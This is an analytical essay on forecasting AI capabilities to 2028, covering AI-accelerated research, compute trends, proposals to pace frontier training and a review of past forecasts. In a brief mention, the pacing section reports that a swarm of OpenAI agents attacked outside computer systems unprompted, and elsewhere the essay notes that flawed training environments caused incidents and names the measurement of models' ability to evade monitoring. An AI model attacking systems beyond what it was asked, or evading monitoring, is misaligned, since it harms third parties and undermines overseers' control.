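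The dispute is partly about how to divide credit for a joint effect. Suppose AI doubled research labour and Anthropic doubled research compute in response. Without the additional chips, progress would have been only 2^0.55 (about 1.46) times as fast as before. Without AI, Anthropic might not have bought the chips. AI would have started the acceleration, and the chips would have made it about twice as large.

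### The reasoning speed-up, arriving late

nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the change. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025 were about the same size, and in 2024 AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Both may therefore have the same cause: reinforcement learning on a large scale, which Anthropic adopted later. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so the same doubling would have been enough for it to catch up and take the lead.

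This reading also explains why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. If Anthropic was catching up with a method OpenAI already used, its trend would bend more sharply than the industry's.

The timing is a problem for this explanation, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before its trend steepened. Anthropic may have needed that long to expand reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's gains came almost immediately. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It is closer to nostalgebraist on late 2025, when it thinks factors other than AI contributed, so the two disagree mainly about why the fast pace has lasted.

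The explanations predict different things for 2027. If Anthropic simply adopted a better training method late, its scores should keep rising at the present rate or more slowly. If AI is doing more and more of the research, they should rise faster with each generation of models. If research compute is the main cause, progress should follow the number of chips given to researchers, and a company that moved chips back to serving customers would slow down. Anthropic has begun to publish measures of how much of the research AI does and how the company allocates compute, which could help distinguish these explanations.

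### How much labour AI adds

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress with AI alone would take four to nine times as much research labour. Better algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute. If they supply half and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. She allows for a range of two to three, and assumes that labour and compute matter about equally for research, which means labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

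She adds that faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. In the equation that Whitfill and his co-authors use, a single increase in labour likewise raises the growth of efficiency for a while, and then the growth falls back. AI's contribution must keep increasing for progress to stay at double speed. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times the labour, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

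Staff reports are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up work. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, and their tools were much weaker, but the error shows how badly people can judge their own speed.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the gain from the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, their total output rose by 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. The result hardly changes if they now spend more or less time on code. But it may overstate the gain, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and researchers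 may produce tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

In Greenblatt's formula, 2.5 times the labour makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of overall progress, the total speeds up by about a third, which is at the bottom of METR's range. Models have improved since Kwa wrote in July, and AI also helps with work other than code, so AI's contribution is probably larger by now. Cotra's tenfold figure may also be too high. If Anthropic's training runs have grown as little as recent estimates suggest, algorithms supply nearly all of its progress, and doubling their pace takes about 3.5 times the labour at first.

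METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly AI tools are changing. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model. The task suits AI well because anyone can measure a script's running time immediately, whereas choosing which question to study gives no such feedback.

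### What AI researchers can do so far

AI helps much more with engineering than with deciding what to research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggested such contributions could come soon.

Anthropic gave a similar account in April 2026 in the system card for Mythos Preview (the report published with the model). Kwa quotes the card as placing the acceleration "in engineering execution rather than research judgment". At the time, Anthropic considered the overall effect well short of a doubling. By August, its private estimate was just below a doubling.

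For now, AI mostly speeds up the engineering around experiments. That makes research compute more valuable, because people can prepare more experiments than their chips can run. If AI also became good at choosing experiments, researchers would learn more from each one and make more progress with the same chips. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects this soon. Extending the trend in Anthropic's internal data, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That will happen only if research judgement proves no harder to automate than engineering.

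### Labour that runs on chips

AI labour uses compute, so a company that automates more of its research needs chips both for the agents and for the experiments they design.

The equation with labour shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI did all of the research work, and that the amount of work grew with both the number of chips running the agents and the efficiency of the models. If the chips for agents and for experiments grew at the same rate, then:

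growth rate of A = 0.95 × (growth rate of compute + 0.67 × growth rate of A)

Efficiency now appears on both sides of the equation, because better algorithms produce better AI researchers. Solving the equation shows efficiency growing about 2.6 times as fast as compute. With human researchers, compute growth had a weight of only 0.31, and the rest came from hiring. Full automation would therefore make algorithmic progress much faster and much more dependent on new chips.

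The result depends on the product of 0.95 and 0.67, about 0.64, which is equivalent to Davidson's r when the number of chips is fixed. Because it is below 1, progress would gradually fade if companies stopped adding chips. If it were above 1, AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on existing chips, and planned compute would no longer determine the pace. The 0.64 is a rough estimate for one company from a period when people did nearly all the research, so a value above 1 is possible.

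## Decisions by companies and governments to slow training

A company that orders chips for 2028 has to pay for them, but it doesn't have to train larger models with them. If final training runs take as small a share of its compute as they did at OpenAI in 2024, it could cancel the largest one and still use nearly all its chips for customers and experiments.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose slowing AI progress through a law or voluntary agreement that limits how much compute companies use to make models more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety research or to serve outside users. The proposed definition of capabilities work is broad because a narrow one would let companies relabel the work and continue it. If nearly all research and development counted, halving it would have freed about a third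 of OpenAI's 2024 compute for other uses. Anthropic expects its published figures on compute allocation to change if companies agree to slow down together.

### Anthropic's postponed run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had sharply accelerated AI research since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

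The only commitment in Amodei's plan was Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun. The rest of the plan would require AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which may be legally difficult without government support, and the United States to coordinate with China.

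In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to work such as alignment and security. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the delay.

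One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2, so the company has plenty to work on during the pause. The transfer of 100 staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

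Anthropic has also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei recommends that legislation set a period of more than 60 days. If a new model would double the pace of research, waiting 14 days to use it would delay progress by a week at the new pace, and waiting 60 days would delay it by a month. The delay recurs with every generation, so four generations by the end of 2028 would add up to four weeks under Anthropic's rule and four months under a 60-day rule. The actual delay is probably shorter, because a single new model is unlikely to double the pace.

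All of these measures are voluntary. Anthropic can start the run or drop the waiting period at any time, although its evaluators could report it. Dave Karpf, a critic of the plan, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that this kind of monitoring is weak, drawing a comparison with bank supervisors, who have influence only when a government can impose serious penalties. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a binding law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. So far, this proposal is only an outline.

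### A common limit on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November, he proposed a different kind of limit. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

A limit on loss covers better algorithms as well as larger runs, whereas a limit on FLOP covers only larger runs. One METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers a limit on loss for this reason. FLOP limits also look weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models took. backslashN considers this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. About 25,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in four months, and a government could hide 25,000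 far more easily than a million. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods.

Kaplan has three objections to using loss to limit training, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese press report by 凤凰网科技. Loss does not capture progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises), and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

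Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately crude example of how to cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing one a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick could be enough. Raising the loss on 1 per cent of tokens by 14 would raise the average by 0.14, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities came back. But a company may have good reasons to change its tokens or training objective, so auditors would have to decide which changes count as cheating.

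Pachocki had already raised the first of Kaplan's objections, and his limits would use other measurements besides loss. Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. So they disagree mainly about how heavily to weigh loss. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on loss, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but think other ways to slow progress would work better.

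The proposal is not binding, and OpenAI and Anthropic have only published their models' losses. Any limit would have to account for existing models, because each company has an unreleased model with a lower loss than its best public one. If both stopped pretraining today, they could still release better models for some time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order Trump issued the same day introduced the term as the administration's new name for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as participants in the meeting.

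The companies promised four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later legislation, and Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force.

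None of the accord's reported terms limits the compute, loss or speed of training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the accord as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices, and thinks a discussion of loss could further its goals. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres when he presented the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The accord as it stands is therefore no reason to lower a forecast for 2028.

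### How a limit can store up a jump

Suppose a limit keeps every company's models at their present level for a year. Companies still receive new chips, and researchers still test ideas in small experiments. If the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, a company would have 15 times as much effective compute when the limit ends. By the Llama comparison, that would add ten or eleven points on Epoch AI's index, about three quarters of a normal year's gain. The company could make that gain with a single training run lasting a few months.

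Larsen and colleagues call the stored-up progress an overhang, and note that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. A limit on loss stores up unused algorithms, moving chips away from capabilities research stores up chips, and delaying deployment stores up finished models. Unused algorithms can also leak or be stolen, which would help developers who ignore the limit.

The chart in their December 2026 analysis assumes a cap on general capabilities as a whole. When a company breaks the cap or the cap ends, catch-up growth could quickly bring capability back close to its original trend. They note that Pachocki's proposal would leave somewhat less room for catch-up growth, because companies could keep improving their models after pretraining.

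The size of the jump depends on how much research continues under the cap. If AI does a growing share of that research, holding models at one level slows the search for better methods. Researchers would also miss methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs. Either effect reduces the progress that accumulates under the cap and makes some of the delay permanent.

OpenAI may have gone through something similar by accident, if the sudden fall in its loss in 2026 came from a backlog of unused pretraining methods. Reinforcement learning kept improving its models in the meantime, and it could do the same under a limit that applied only to loss.

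An overhang is not a decisive argument against a limit. Larsen and colleagues argue that a temporary limit does more harm than good only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that companies might lift the limit gradually or keep it permanently. They would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms so that a smaller overhang builds up.

For a forecast of December 2028, a limit's end date matters as much as its length. A one-year limit ending in December 2027 would leave companies a year to catch up, so it might have little visible effect by December 2028. If the same limit ended in December 2028, almost all of its effect would still be visible.

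### Competition, China and investors

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, a company that paused alone for six months would probably fall behind its American competitors and lose at least half its lead over Chinese models. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

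One answer is to slow China down as well. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose, and agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Cooperation with China looks harder. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Trump has rejected calls to work with it on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

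Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that two of Amodei's competitors, Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to his September essay on slowing down. But Karpf doubts that companies racing for customers and investors can restrain themselves, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

That debut raised $81 billion on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one gives no sign that investors punish a short delay. They have little reason to while paying customers are waiting for the same chips. They would have more reason to punish a cap lasting a year or more, because OpenAI and Anthropic need their revenue to grow very fast to pay for the compute they plan to use, and customers may not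 keep spending more on models that have stopped improving.

### Delays and caps over two years

The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If it would otherwise keep doing so, and every leading company observed the same limit, the frontier in December 2028 would be lower by roughly this many points:

| Limit | If companies make up none of the lost time | If they make up half |
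|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Six-month cap in 2027 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Cap from January 2027 to the end of 2028 | 28 | No time to catch up |

Other uncertainties are of similar size. The forecast differs by about two points depending on whether compute grows sixfold over the two years, as the chip trend implies, or 3.7-fold, as analysts' spending forecasts imply. It differs by more than nine points depending on whether algorithmic efficiency improves threefold or tenfold a year. A six-week delay is therefore too small to invalidate a forecast based on planned compute, and it matters even less if only one company waits. A cap for the full two years would prevent nearly all the expected progress, even with the data centres built on schedule.

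The present commitments could delay training by weeks, or by a few months if Anthropic extends its wait and others follow. A lasting cap would take a law or an enforceable agreement, because every company is free to leave the present commitments. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. But Congress would first have to pass such a law, and a complete cap starting in January 2028 would lower the December 2028 score by at most 14 points.

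## How past forecasts have fared and what one for 2028 looks like

Unless a law or agreement caps training, what AI can do in December 2028 will depend mainly on how fast training runs grow and how fast methods improve. Forecasters have made numerical predictions about both for years, and enough of the target dates have passed to check how accurate those predictions were.

### Forecasts of compute

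Lohn and Musser (2022) argued in *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that the largest training runs could not keep growing as they had. Since 2012 the compute for such runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year. At Google's rental prices, a run on that trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than the annual output of the American economy by June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay the last of these dates by less than a year, so Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break well before 2026. They thought it might have broken already, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date.

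They were right about the slowdown. Training compute grew about 850-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4.5 in early 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. They were less accurate about the slowdown's consequences, expecting researchers to turn from ever larger general models to methods for particular problems, as DeepMind had done with AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. They also doubted that better hardware and algorithms could fully make up for slower growth in compute. Companies kept building general models, and progress sped up in 2024.

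Two years later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started from the slower trend. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every seven months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine. On that basis, frontier models could have 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute and a million times its effective compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

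That deadline hasn't passed yet, but we can check the pace. Doubling every seven months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would put the largest run of December 2026 at about 85 times GPT-4's compute. If Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is right, the actual multiple is about 15. But efficiency may have grown faster than CNAS assumed. Effective compute is now nearly four times what the CNAS trends imply if efficiency rose sixfold a year, but only about a quarter if it rose threefold. Nearly three years on, we can't say whether the projection of effective compute was too high or too low.

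Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, from April 2025, is easier to score because it gives yearly figures.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Outcome or best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Leading company's chips, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI's plan) |
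| Largest training run finished by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | About 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

Dean's forecast was close on chips, somewhat too low on spending, and about 13 times too high on the largest training run. Much of that last error came from the share of compute he assigned to training. He expected the leading company to have 9 per cent of the world's 18 million H100-equivalents and to use 40 per cent of its chips for training. That makes about 650,000 chips, which would perform 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months at 30 per cent of top speed. But final training runs took only about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Replacing 40 per cent with 7 per cent lowers Dean's result to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over twice the estimate for Fable 5.0.

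Kumar and Manning (2025) used the same assumption in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published that month. They expected companies to have released between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with two in April 2025. They took the 40 per cent from Dean for 2025 and 2026. For the growth of AI compute, they averaged Dean's estimate of 3.4-fold a year with a historical rate of 6.3-fold, giving Dean's estimate three times the weight. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP makes the higher counts look unlikely. It also counts against both forecasts, because they rely on the same guess about how companies divide their chips.

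### Forecasts of capability

In May 2022, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2022) made a two-year forecast in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He reasoned that larger models were still improving as predicted and that the big companies had many more chips on the way. He expected $10 million training runs to become routine, which they did. He also thought companies would stop adding parameters to dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) and train them on more text instead, as the Chinchilla law recommends.

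Gwern's technical reasoning held up much better than his guess about how companies would behave. He saw great promise in letting models write out their reasoning and then training them on their own best answers. OpenAI released o1, which works roughly like this, four months after his two-year forecast period ended. In later notes, he says his most important error was predicting that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT six months after he made that prediction.

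In a larger test at the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals, to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
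| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters correctly expected large gains in every area. They were slightly too optimistic about AI's ability to fix software and too pessimistic about its ability to hack and use a computer. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent, and this helped some of the forecasters. Their revenue forecast was less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

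Over a longer period, the annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, most of them for the following year, and rated 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so it's unclear from the record whether the forecasting was poor or the questions were difficult.

The AI 2027 scenario also made detailed predictions about capability. Its authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded their own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts real progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. By the middle of 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The grades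 depend on how the predictions are averaged. In February, counting every prediction equally gave a higher figure, 75 per cent, because seven of the 15 were about compute and most of those had come true.

Anthropic made one of the few dated capability forecasts for the end of 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company as telling the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic based the date on an essay Amodei had published in October 2024. The forecast has a few months left, and it looks better in some fields than in others. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026. But METR found that models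 at Anthropic could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models.

The forecasts of chips and spending were therefore good or somewhat too low, while the forecasts of training runs were much too high. Capability forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others, but usually by less. Judging by the Llama results, a training run 13 times smaller than expected should lower a model's score on Epoch AI's index by roughly ten points, or eight to nine months of recent progress. But if AI advanced at 80 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, it was about three months behind that scenario by mid-2026. Better methods probably made up for much of the shortfall in compute, so the capability forecasts were more accurate than the forecasts of training compute behind them.

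### Where forecasts go wrong

Trends in compute often stop holding when companies change their methods, as they did with reasoning models. Dean allowed for this change and expected reinforcement learning to take half of the leading company's training compute in 2025 and almost all of it by late 2027. But he assumed that the company's total training compute would keep growing with the number of chips.

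The starting date can matter as much as the method. A forecaster who fitted a line to the two years before April 2024 would have predicted about half of the next two years' gain on Epoch AI's index. Revenue gives a more extreme example. Wiblin calculates that over five and a half months to May 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. Even at its longer-term rate of about tenfold a year, it would get there before 2030, so neither trend can last. Lohn and Musser used the same kind of reasoning about training costs. This reasoning can show that a trend must end, but not when it will end or how fast growth will be afterwards.

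Benchmarks stop being useful as models approach the highest possible score. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 per cent. To reach that, a single model would have had to beat the combined results of all the models Epoch AI had tested, which had together solved only 87 per cent of the problems. METR's time horizons now have a similar limit. The longest task in METR's collection takes a person about 30 hours, while Anthropic's scores on other tests suggested a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos. A forecast of a one-month horizon may therefore come true without anyone being able to measure it.

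Forecasts of compute are hard to check when training compute is undisclosed. *How did Leo do?* reviews the 2024 predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and its scorecard rates the pace of scaling as on track. That rating is fair for data centres but doubtful for training runs, given the latest estimates. The AI Futures Project was more careful, guessing in February that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5 but describing its uncertainty as extremely wide.

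A surprising result also tends to fit several theories. In spring 2026 Mythos seemed to bring about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in only two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed four possible reasons:

- Anthropic was catching up, or the score was a fluke.
- The company had used an unusually large amount of training compute.
- Models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks.
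- AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Todd favoured the first two. In July, Wiblin noted that the next model had returned to the old rate of progress, and he too thought the size of Mythos was enough to explain the jump. By November, METR had data on more models and judged that the acceleration had lasted and that AI had caused most of it. Each explanation was reasonable at the time, but none had predicted the jump, and a theory deserves more credit if its supporters say in advance what the next model should score.

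In January 2026 Wiblin offered a different explanation: more than half of 2025's gains might have come from longer reasoning, which would soon make AI too expensive to use. He has since changed his mind. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, later found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3 per cent of the cost of human labour. Models were using more tokens mainly because they were doing longer tasks.

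### Effective compute in December 2028

A forecast of effective compute needs two growth rates. The ranges below are illustrative, not estimates with a known probability of being right.

| | Growth per year | Growth over two years | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest runs | 2.5- to 5-fold | 6- to 25-fold | 0.8–1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3- to 20-fold | 9- to 400-fold | 1.0–2.6 |
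| Effective compute (both low to both high) | 7.5- to 100-fold | 56- to 10,000-fold | 1.8–4.0 |

The low rate for training compute matches recent growth in chip sales, which Epoch AI expects to limit the leading companies more as their share of the world's chips rises. The high rate assumes that a company's compute quadruples each year and that a growing share of it goes to the company's largest run. Growing at these rates from 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run would use between 2 × 10^27 and 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028. The low rate for efficiency is close to the best-known estimate for pretraining, and the high rate is Epoch AI's estimate from the Llama 3.1 models.

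Multiplying the middle values gives about 750-fold growth in effective compute. It would be unlucky for both inputs to land at the same end of their ranges, so 56 to 10,000 is too wide if they are independent. Suppose that each range has an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The widths of the ranges, 0.6 and 1.65 powers of ten, then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

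√(0.6² + 1.65²) ≈ 1.75

The 80 per cent range for effective compute is therefore 1.75 powers of ten wide, from about 100-fold to 5,700-fold. Efficiency accounts for 88 per cent of the variance. Knowing the exact size of every training run in 2028 would narrow the range only to 1.65 powers of ten, while knowing the exact gain in efficiency would narrow it to 0.6.

The two inputs are probably correlated. A company with more chips can do both larger training runs and more experiments, so a year of fast growth in compute may also bring better algorithms. A correlation of 0.5 widens the range to 75–7,600-fold. The inputs could also move in opposite directions, because a company that uses more of its chips for experiments has fewer left for the final training run. A correlation of −0.5 narrows the range to 140–4,000-fold.

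The model by Whitfill and his co-authors ties AI progress much more closely to compute. If research compute were the only input to algorithmic progress and grew as fast as training compute, efficiency would grow 2.4-fold a year at the low rate of compute growth and 4.6-fold at the high rate. Effective compute would rise 36-fold to 530-fold over the two years. Planned compute would then determine nearly the whole result, provided the model's exponents were right and companies divided their chips as expected. But both efficiency rates are below the sixfold rate that Epoch AI estimated from its index, so something other than research compute has probably mattered too.

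At about nine points per tenfold increase, the range for independent inputs corresponds to a gain of 18 to 34 points on Epoch AI's index, with a midpoint of 26. Extending the current trend of 14 points a year for two years gives a gain of 28. This agreement only weakly supports the forecast, because several of the efficiency estimates come from the same index.

Forecasting points instead of efficiency removes some of the uncertainty. Using Llama 3.1, we would estimate that efficiency grows 20-fold a year, but that ten times the compute adds only about 6.5 points. Using Llama 2, we would estimate fourfold growth and about 10.6 points. Over two years, the two estimates of the efficiency gain differ 25-fold, but the estimates of the points added by better methods differ by only about four (17 and 13).

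Nobody knows whether methods will keep improving at the same pace. If the present pace adds about 15 points to the index over two years, half that pace would add seven or eight and double would add 30. The index's growth nearly doubled in 2024, so such a change is possible. Varying training compute across its whole range changes the forecast by only about five points. Algorithms are therefore still the largest source of uncertainty, because their future pace of improvement is unknown rather than because estimates of past efficiency differ so much.

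The largest training run of 2028 could also fall outside the illustrative range. If it were no bigger than today's largest, better methods alone would raise effective compute 9-fold to 400-fold. No growth is a realistic case, because the largest runs hardly grew between GPT-4.5 and Fable 5.0.

### Current timelines

Most published timelines predict when AI will reach a milestone such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody knows how many index points such a milestone would take, so forecasters also have to estimate how much capability it requires. That estimate often matters more to the forecast than the growth of compute.

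The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. It calls such a system an automated coder. Its full model includes growth in compute, but one of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, also uses a simple calculation that leaves compute out. It starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

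months left = doubling time × log2((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

In mid-2026, Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, the speed-up needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4, which would bring the date forward to summer 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would push it back to early 2030.

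His colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. All the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they give earlier dates than they would if they allowed for new laws. The group also calls it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability.

In spring 2026, Todd thought current trends would lead to something like AGI in three to four years, or in one to two if progress accelerated. Wiblin considers fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. Of the five developments that shortened his timeline in 2026, only Anthropic's larger pretraining run for Mythos directly concerns training compute. He thinks compute will matter more later, when a shortage of chips for experiments could limit the benefit of automated research. He also expects that by about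 2030, AI companies will be using so much of the world's chip production that they can no longer grow by taking chips from other industries.

These dates have moved much more than the plans for data centres have. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress than the AI 2027 forecasters did, describes how they moved towards its later dates during 2025 and back again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. New information about data centres can't explain that change, because in mid-2026 the group's model still used the compute projections of December 2025.
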